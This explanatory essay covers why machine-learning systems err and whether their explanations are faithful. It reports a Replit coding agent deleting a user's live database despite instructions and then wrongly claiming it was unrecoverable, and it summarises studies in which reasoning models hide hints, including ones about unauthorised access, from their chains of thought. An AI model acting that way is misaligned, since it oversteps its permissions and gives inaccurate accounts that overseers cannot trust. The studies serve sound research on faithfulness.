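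D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet fifty times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet images and on distorted copies. They did the same with thirty versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on a far bigger image collection. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

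| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The fifty ResNets scored almost the same on ordinary images, but their scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. Developers could not have used the ordinary scores to predict which networks would cope best with distortion. The larger network, trained on more data, was more accurate on every test, but its accuracy still differed between seeds, and for images with altered contrast the differences grew.

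Even on ordinary images, the fifty ResNets made similar numbers of mistakes, but not the same ones. On average, any two of them gave different answers for 16 per cent of the images, and when two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Whether the system misclassifies a particular photograph can therefore depend on the seed.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a medical system much like Google's earlier one. They trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between the networks on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave nearly the same probabilities of disease for photographs from the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for photographs from the new camera. Only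 287 photographs came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

Researchers trained 100 versions of BERT, a text model from 2018, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how closely they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and American employment figures was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others.

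Developers are unlikely to train a leading language model fifty times just to vary the seed, so there is little direct evidence of this kind for the largest current models. Mao and colleagues provide similar evidence from two copies of OLMo 2, which scored alike before training on rewards and far apart afterwards, though the copies also differed in training data.

### Patterns that people don't see

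A network can misclassify a photograph after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial examples. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced them to the data, though for years many researchers had regarded them as faults in the networks.

The researchers deliberately built a training set with wrong labels. For each photograph, such as one of a dog, they picked another category at random, such as "cat". They changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network classified the photograph as a cat, then labelled it "cat" in the new set. A person looking through the set would see animals and objects with the wrong names. Because the categories were random, a network could predict the labels only from the tiny pixel changes, not from anything a person can recognise in the photographs.

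A new network trained on this dataset nevertheless did well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label well but a slight alteration destroys or reverses them. Using them lowers the loss, and further photographs of the same kind contain them too, so training on more data doesn't teach the network to stop using them.

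Later papers dispute parts of this explanation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples exploit such features but argues that others are blind spots in one particular set of weights. If so, someone investigating a single misclassified photograph would first have to find out whether the error came from the data or from that one network.

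### The right reward and the wrong goal

A correct reward can fit more than one goal. CoinRun is a simple video game where a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

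The reward worked as its designers intended, but in the training levels a policy of running right earns the same rewards as a policy of fetching the coin, so the policy gradient provides no way to distinguish them. Training on more levels of the same design would not have helped. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent trained on 100,000 different levels. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.1 per cent of levels, hardly more than the 55.5 per cent of a baseline agent. The small difference could be due to the agent being better at staying alive.

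When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. A maze task required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese near the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. It is therefore hard to know in advance how much variety a task needs.

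The idea that the agent learned to run right is only a guess that fits its behaviour. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Yet its value function, the part that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The value function and the part that chose the agent's actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

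### Why language models state falsehoods

Language models learn from far more text than any of these systems, and they still make things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered two or three in ten trials. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spells the word out and finds the single D, so a better model can fix that error. The birthday error is harder to fix because a birthday is an arbitrary fact that a model can't work out by reasoning.

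Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI. Their argument begins with an easier task than writing, which is to sort statements into true and false when half are true and half are false. Any language model can do this sorting. It accepts a statement if it gives the statement a probability above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

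rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of valid statements / number of false statements) − δ

The sorter can do no better than chance on the birthday of someone who never appears in the training text, so its error is close to one half and the first term is close to 1. The second term is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's own output passes the threshold and how often the training text does. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a sizeable δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

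So a model that matches its training text closely has to produce falsehoods about facts it could not learn, even if every sentence in that text is true. Kalai and colleagues use Turing's method to estimate how many. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem is weaker because it subtracts further terms, the largest of which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 18 per cent with 100 million.

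Developers could train the model to admit what it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of guessing a date correctly would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. The accuracy reward used to train DeepSeek's R1-Zero created the same incentive, since only a correct final answer earned it.

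One proposal is to tell the model in the question how sure it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for a wrong answer to match. If the required confidence is 90 per cent, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose 9, and abstaining would score 0. Answering when 80 per cent sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so the model would do better to abstain.

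The main objection is that the theorem does not cover the chatbots people use. It applies to well-calibrated pretrained models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. They give the example of a program that has a list of questions and answers, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never states a falsehood. Later training often makes models less well calibrated, so we can learn little about finished chatbots from the guaranteed minimum. For them, the explanation rests on the argument about incentives. That argument is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment in which changing the grading produced a model that made fewer things up. It also doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from benchmarks and how much from other parts of training.

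### Explaining a rate and explaining an error

Even if the whole argument is right, it explains only the rate of errors. It shows why a model is likely to get an obscure birthday wrong, but not why DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. It would have explained 2 July or 16 June equally well. We also can't use it to predict which of the birthdays that occur once in the training text the model will get wrong.

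Most of the explanations above can't show why a classifier made a particular mistake. A power law predicts roughly how many photographs it will get wrong, but not which ones. Knowing the share of wrong labels in ImageNet doesn't establish that one of them caused a given mistake. The shortcut explanation comes closer, because an investigator who suspects that the ink affected a diagnosis can remove it from that photograph and see whether the diagnosis changes.

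The faulty SpamAssassin rule explained both the large number of misjudged messages and the extra points on any single message. Google's system missed 66 eye photographs. The size of the collection and the doctors' disagreements help explain why it missed dozens instead of none, but not why it passed a particular patient's retina as healthy. Gulshan and colleagues could not explain that either, because they did not know which features of the photographs their networks were using.

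## What would count as explaining an error?

Suppose a village installs a camera to protect its sheep. A network classifies every animal that walks past, and if the output is "wolf", the system texts the farmers. One morning in January it texts them about a neighbour's husky. A farmer who asks "why did it do that?" could be asking any of these questions:

- Which part of the photograph made the difference?
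- What computation led from the photograph to the output "wolf"?
- What in the training produced that computation?
- Which human decision let the error reach the farmers' phones?

Suppose the dog was standing in snow, and the network would have output "husky" for the same dog on grass. Certain units in the network respond to large white areas and raise the score for "wolf". Training produced these units because most of the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow and most of the huskies stood in gardens. The supplier tested the camera only on photographs from the same collection, and the village let it send texts without anyone checking the picture first.

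Each of these answers could be true even if the others were different. The snow could have hidden the husky's white face markings, which normally count as evidence for a husky, instead of raising the wolf score directly. Putting the dog on grass would change the output in either case, but a black Labrador in snow would risk being called a wolf only if white areas raise the wolf score directly.

The white-area units could also have come from wrong labels, if the people who labelled the photographs had often mistaken huskies in snow for wolves. Knowing the training data isn't enough to explain the January error. Even if nine in ten training wolves stood in snow, the network could have misjudged this dog because of its ears.

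A complete account of the network would also not show whether the supplier knew about the problem. Nobody could have learned from reading the faulty SpamAssassin rule that a developer had already corrected it.

### Why a wolf and not a husky?

The question about the photograph is still incomplete, because the answer depends on what the farmer expected instead. A classifier could be as simple as the spam filter, adding up points for features that somebody has named and picking the animal with the highest total.

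| Feature in the photograph | Wolf | Husky | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Grey coat | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Collar | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The ears contribute the most to the wolf's total. They also best explain why the answer was "wolf" and not "sheep", since they account for 2 of the 4 points between those animals. But they contribute nothing to the 1-point lead over "husky", because a husky gets the same 2 points for them. The snow puts the wolf 1.5 points ahead of the husky, the coat adds another 0.5, and the collar takes 1 away.

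A contrastive explanation compares what happened with a particular alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a good one names a cause of the actual outcome that has no counterpart in the alternative case. Here, the snow is such a cause. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, found that people usually want this kind of explanation even when they don't mention the alternative.

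A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. Without the snow, the totals would have been 3.0 for "wolf" and 3.5 for "husky". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people explanations of this kind for automated decisions about them, partly because nobody has to understand the inside of the model to produce one. If f is the model, x the actual input and y′ the output the person wanted, the task is to find the input x′ that makes

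d(x, x′) as small as possible, provided that f(x′) = y′

where d measures how far apart two inputs are.

How useful the explanation is depends heavily on the choice of d. If d measures the total change in the pixels, the nearest photograph that the network classifies as a husky may look identical to the original, like the altered photographs that Ilyas and colleagues used. The explanation would then be true but wouldn't help the farmer. If d measures changes that a person would notice, the nearest photograph might be the original with the snow removed.

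There may also be several good answers. In the table, the output would also have been "husky" if the collar had counted for a little more than twice as much. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, warn that a set of counterfactuals can confuse people by suggesting conflicting actions, and that whoever provides the explanation can pick the one that suits them. For example, a supplier would probably rather tell the village that the dog needed a bigger collar than that the camera doesn't work in snow.

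### Convincing explanations and true ones

Most people would accept "huskies look like wolves" as an explanation. It is plausible because a person might make the same mistake for the same reason. An explanation is faithful only if it identifies what caused the output, and people can't judge that by how sensible the explanation sounds.

One way to test an explanation is to change the alleged cause, leave everything else alone, and check whether the output changes. In the imaginary classifier, removing the pointed ears lowers the totals to 2.5 for "wolf" and 1.5 for "husky". "Wolf" still leads by 1 point, so the ears don't explain why the classifier chose it over "husky". Removing the snow instead changes the output to "husky".

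The test is harder with a real photograph because something has to replace the snow. If the tester puts in grass and the output changes to "husky", the network may be treating grass as evidence for a husky, since the training huskies stood in gardens. Trying sand and tarmac as well would help to rule this out. A clumsy edit can also produce a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handled the original.

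An error can also have several causes, and removing just one may not correct it. Suppose a forest behind the dog adds another 1.5 points to "wolf", so the totals are now 6.0 for "wolf" and 3.5 for "husky". Removing either the snow or the forest leaves "wolf" ahead by 4.5 to 3.5, and only removing both changes the output to "husky". A tester who removed one at a time and looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Checking the scores would reveal the mistake, because the "wolf" score falls each time.

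The same test works for the other questions, but with a different change. To test a claim about the computation, researchers alter the activity of the units inside the network. To test a claim about the training data, they can remove the suspect photographs and train again, preferably with several random seeds. A human decision usually can't be rerun, so an investigator has to judge from records and interviews whether somebody would have stopped the text if they had looked at the picture.

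Bove and colleagues argue that developers should check an explanation's faithfulness before assessing anything else about it, and point out that they can do this without involving users. They concede that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure faithfulness. An unfaithful explanation is dangerous because users may accept it without noticing that anything is wrong.

Explanations can differ even when they are faithful. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of scoring the parts of an input, start from different assumptions, so Bove and colleagues expect their results to differ even when both are faithful. In the table, one method might rank features by their points for "wolf" and put the ears first, while another might rank them by their effect on the lead over "husky" and put the snow first. Both rankings are correct, but a farmer who isn't told what each one measures will think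 one must be wrong.

### What the law requires

Several laws give people a right to some explanation of automated decisions about them. In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy. The rating company later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it gave her showed very good credit. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that the information she had received did not match the facts.

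In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people in CK's position demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. It must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

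An expert appointed in Vienna wanted CK to receive much more, so that she could check the company's account. This included the formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not grant her all of this. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets override the right of access.

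*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets a different standard. It lets people ask an organisation what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, so it comes closer to the question of which human decision let an error through.

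The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but will probably have little practical effect until the end of next year. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the August date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept it as the general starting date and did not postpone Article 86. But the article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and education, and the amendments postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

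In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders who refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender used, but the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender could give "length of residence" as a reason without saying how many more years would have been enough.

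None of these three rules requires an organisation to explain what in the training led to the decision. A lender could satisfy Regulation B without knowing why its model treats length of residence as it does.

### Testing instead of explaining

Some researchers think it is a mistake to demand explanations. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) want experts to certify how well a system performs by checking its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, which requires no claims about what happens inside the system. Medicine offers a precedent, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

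They mainly criticize explanations produced after the fact, often by a second, simpler model that imitates the first. They argue that if the second model imitated the first perfectly, the first would already be understandable and nobody would need the copy. So the copy must differ from the original somewhere, and its explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most of the explanations were shallow. They don't object to using these tools for debugging, or to models that people can understand directly.

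Testing would have worked well for the village. If the supplier had tested the camera on 1,000 photographs of huskies in snow and it had labelled 300 of them as wolves, the farmers would have known not to rely on it in winter, without anyone needing to know about the white-area units.

But someone would have had to think of testing huskies in snow, just as someone would have had to think of testing the imaginary spam filter on mail from 2010. Explaining one error can suggest what to test next. Once the villagers know that snow caused the false alarm, they can test the camera on other dogs in snow and on wolves where there is no snow.

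The argument about imperfect copies is also weaker for a single error than for a whole model. An explanation of the January alarm only has to be right about one photograph, not reproduce everything the network does, and the farmers can test it by changing the snow.

Certification is least useful to someone who has already suffered from an error. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet had held a certificate showing that its assessments were right 98 per cent of the time. The certificate would have given the phone company a good reason to use them, but it would not have helped CK show that her assessment was among the other 2 per cent. The Court of Justice reasoned that people can't make full use of their right to contest a decision unless they understand why it was made. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, makes the same argument for Article 86.

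This reply to Afroogh and colleagues works only if the explanation is faithful. Someone who believed that her address had counted against her might spend months disputing it when something else had decided the result.

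## Can a system say why it made an error?

The village's camera cannot answer the farmer's question because its network outputs only the name of an animal, just as the spam filter outputs only a probability. Nobody trained either system to produce reasons. A supplier could add a second model that writes captions such as "pointed ears, grey coat", but the captions would only be the second model's guesses about the first.

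A language model asked about its own mistake will produce an answer, usually a fluent and specific one. Researchers have tested how often these answers are true, mostly by causing an error themselves and checking whether the answer identifies the cause.

### The explanation is a new output

Suppose the village had used a chatbot that accepts photographs. It answers "wolf", the farmer asks why, and it writes that the animal has pointed ears and a grey coat. The model produces this explanation like all its text, by predicting one token at a time from the conversation so far, which now includes the answer "wolf". Training has made its explanations resemble those in its training text, and people who explain why an animal looks like a wolf mention ears and coats more often than snow. The model could therefore write the same explanation whether its first answer had depended on the ears or the snow.

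Advait Sarkar, a computer scientist, argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) that the explanations these models give for their outputs are not really explanations, because they don't reflect the process that produced the output. He suggested calling them "exoplanations", since they come from outside that process. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues more cautiously that the explanation comes from a separate computation, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses the information that led to the answer.

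In the usual design, a model that explains its answer later in the same conversation can use the internal numbers it computed for the earlier tokens, as well as the words themselves, so some trace of what decided the answer may still be available. But ordinary training does little to make the model use that trace, because neither the loss on demonstrations nor a reward model's score depends on whether an explanation matches the computation. A model can therefore learn to describe the addition method taught in school while adding numbers in a quite different way.

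### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent was a language model that could write code and run commands. *The Register* and *Fortune* reported, largely from Lemkin's own posts, that the agent deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing without his permission.

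When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission and had "panicked" after getting empty results. It also told him he couldn't undo the deletion because it had destroyed every earlier version.

The deletion was real, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly. The agent had said the database could not be restored, but Lemkin tried and it worked. The agent's conversation presumably contained the command it had run, so it could describe the deletion by repeating that text. Whether Replit could restore the data depended on a system outside the conversation. The agent described both with the same confidence, so Lemkin could not have told from the wording which statement was wrong.

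Nobody has produced evidence for or against the claim about panic. A person might well write "I panicked" after deleting a database, so a model trained on human text would be likely to write it too, whatever had happened inside the network. The claim also wouldn't have helped Replit prevent another deletion. Masad announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one. This change addressed the human decision that had let the agent reach live data, and it would work whatever had led the agent to run the command.

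### Errors with a known cause

Nobody knew the true cause of the error with Lemkin's database, so the agent's explanation couldn't be checked. Hint experiments avoid this problem. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. The researchers then look for a mention of the hint in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many recent models write before their answer.

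Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space. Chen and colleagues also trained models in set-ups where following the hints earned rewards. The models learned to follow the hints, but in most set-ups they mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

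Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Five of his six kinds of hint added text to the question, and these changed 10,276 answers to the wrong option he had suggested. He used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. By its verdicts, the rate of acknowledgement was 69.7 per cent overall, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token had almost no relation to its rate.

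Young also tried a second way of judging, which searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement that the professor believes something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three other language models judged the cases without a match.

| Hint pointing to the wrong option | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
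| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention of the professor's opinion. A chain of thought can mention the professor, work through the question, and reach his answer by an argument that doesn't seem to depend on his opinion. A reader would then know about the hint without learning that it had determined the answer.

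The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude's verdicts and first by the other method, although Young describes the ranking as stable. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in his experiment and 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition, and DeepSeek's model may have changed in the meantime. Each percentage therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so it doesn't measure the model's general honesty about its errors.

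Whether a hint is helpful or harmful may also matter. Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, a chain of thought is more informative about errors than about correct answers, but the study tested only one model on one kind of puzzle.

### What reaches the user

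Many products show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the answer separately for keywords related to the hint. Keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of 10,506 cases, in both places in 32.4 per cent, in neither in 11.8 per cent, and only in the answer in 0.5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, with keywords in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

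Young interprets this as a difference between what models process and what they disclose, but his keywords are a crude measure. The list for the hint about an earlier conversation includes "consistent", so a chain of thought that calls an option "consistent with the data" would count as acknowledging the hint. Other lists include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation". A long chain of thought is more likely than a short answer to contain such a word. The search also misses paraphrases, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable.

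A simpler reason to expect few keywords in the answers is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one option and didn't ask them to justify it. A reply could be just the letter B, with no mention of a professor. The low figure for answers therefore doesn't show that something in the models suppresses the information, though the user doesn't get it either way.

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence stating that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This sentence made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then asked, in a separate prompt, why the model had chosen it. For three of the four models he tested, the explanations gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8 per cent of cases. For the fourth, they did so in 6.4 per cent.

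These rates are far below those for Young's chains of thought, but the models were smaller and the questions different. The prompt also began the explanation with "Because", which encourages the model to give a reason based on the subject of the question. Even so, an explanation that a model writes after its answer looks like weaker evidence than reasoning written before it.

The second computation could have used the expert's opinion even if the explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh looked for such an influence by altering the activity inside the networks. In one model, an alteration aimed at the expert's choice had a large effect. He then scrambled the labels and repeated the procedure. The resulting alteration should have had nothing to do with the expert, but it produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. He therefore treats the question as open for the three main models.

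### When the reasoning is part of the work

Hint experiments mostly use questions that a model can answer in one step, so the chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. On harder tasks the chain of thought can be essential, as when DeepSeek-R1 spells out "DEEPSEEK" to count the Ds. If the model left out a letter while spelling and then gave the wrong count, the reader would see where the error came from.

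Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model finish. If the answer changes, it depended on the text; if not, the model probably reached it some other way. How often the answer changed varied a great deal from task to task.

The same test works for a single error. Suppose a model's solution contains a sign error in the third line and a wrong answer at the end. Someone can correct the sign and let the model continue from there, preferably several times, because its output may vary by chance. If the final answer is then usually right, the sign error explains the failure. The test doesn't show why the model wrote the wrong sign, and the chain of thought may contain nothing about it.

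### An articulate apology

A detailed confession can make a model seem to understand its own weaknesses. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), an independent study from this October, compared six models' confessions with their performance. Lee asked the models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, who were 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

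DeepSeek V4's explanations contained "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 sessions, far more often than any other model's. It began by thanking the user in 108 of the 114. When Lee presented the texts without any background, DeepSeek V4 matched 23 per cent correctly, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and its average stated confidence was 88 per cent. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 per cent correctly, with an average stated confidence of 67 per cent.

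Some of this contrast is expected, because a model that makes more mistakes has more occasions to blame stereotypes. But the number of mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o got 25 per cent correct and used such a word in only 2 of 114 sessions. How readily a model criticises itself seems to depend partly on the style it has learned.

DeepSeek's explanation could also be true. The model attributed the 17-year-old's formal answer to one of the adults in 90 per cent of cases, which is what a stereotype about formal writing would produce. Lee didn't test whether the explanations were faithful, and she counted words instead of judging what each explanation meant. The study used only three texts on one topic in one language, so it can't show how often models misjudge a writer's age in general. It does give an example of a model that judged poorly but criticised itself fluently,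 so a well-worded apology is no reason to trust a model's next answer.

### Can a model observe its own states?

Some researchers think models have a limited ability to introspect, meaning they can report on their internal states using access that an outside observer lacks. If so, a model's explanation of an error could in principle be more than a guess based on the conversation.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can detect changes to its own internal activity in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called concept injection. He recorded the activity inside a Claude model while it processed a particular word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and treated the difference as a representation of the concept. He then added this difference to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. The prompt explained that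 a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether the model noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It almost never reported one when Lindsey had injected nothing.

The conversation contained no clue about the concept, so the report must have depended on something inside the network. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this but argue that a model could pass the test without monitoring its own states. In Lindsey's experiment, the model was in an unusual state only in the trials with an injected thought, so a general reaction to anything unusual would produce the right answer to "did you notice an injected thought?"

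To tell the two explanations apart, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. A model that could detect interference with its internal activity should not report any here. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but they often reported an injected thought in this condition. When the models were given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and no manipulation, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose no manipulation.

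The result weakens Lindsey's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model he used. A general reaction to unusual states also wouldn't explain how Claude named the concept. However, injecting activity normally makes related words more likely, which could explain the naming. Lederman and Mahowald found that open-weight models could detect that something was wrong but not identify the concept.

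Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, show the model some of the labelled sentences, and have it predict the labels of others. In one such study, by Ji-An and colleagues, the sentences described good and bad behaviour. Models did well, but simple classifiers that had only the initial word representations, before the network had processed them in context, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues sorted the sentences in a way unrelated to their meaning, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. Their earlier success probably came from classifying the sentences rather than their own activity.

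Other evidence for inside knowledge has better controls. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second letter, and trained another model on the same facts about the first. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the other did, so it must have used something that the other could not learn from the examples. It might have worked out its answer and then checked the property, which doesn't require any representation of its own states. The advantage also tended to disappear on more complicated tasks.

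*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's internal activity contains information about its errors that another model's activity does not. The researchers trained simple classifiers to use a model's internal activity on a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. Classifiers that used a different model's activity did about as well in most cases, because models tend to fail on the same questions. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activity gave a small advantage of about 5 per cent for factual questions and none for mathematics.

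This difference makes sense because whether a model has stored someone's birthday depends on its own training, while a hard mathematics problem is hard for most models. But Ashuach and colleagues' classifiers read the model's internal activity directly. Their result shows that some private information about likely errors exists, but the model may still be unable to put it into words.

Singh and colleagues set a high standard for introspection, requiring evidence that a model represents its own states as such, not just that its reports depend on them. A rule that outputs "my activity was altered" whenever some internal number is too large would detect interference reliably without meeting this standard. The distinction matters less to someone who wants to know why a system made an error. A reliable detector would help the farmers whether or not it counted as introspection, but they would need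 to know which kinds of error it had been tested on.

### Training models to explain themselves

Developers could train models to explain themselves faithfully, since ordinary training may do little to encourage it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) produced labelled examples by giving Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recording both answers. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, to what.

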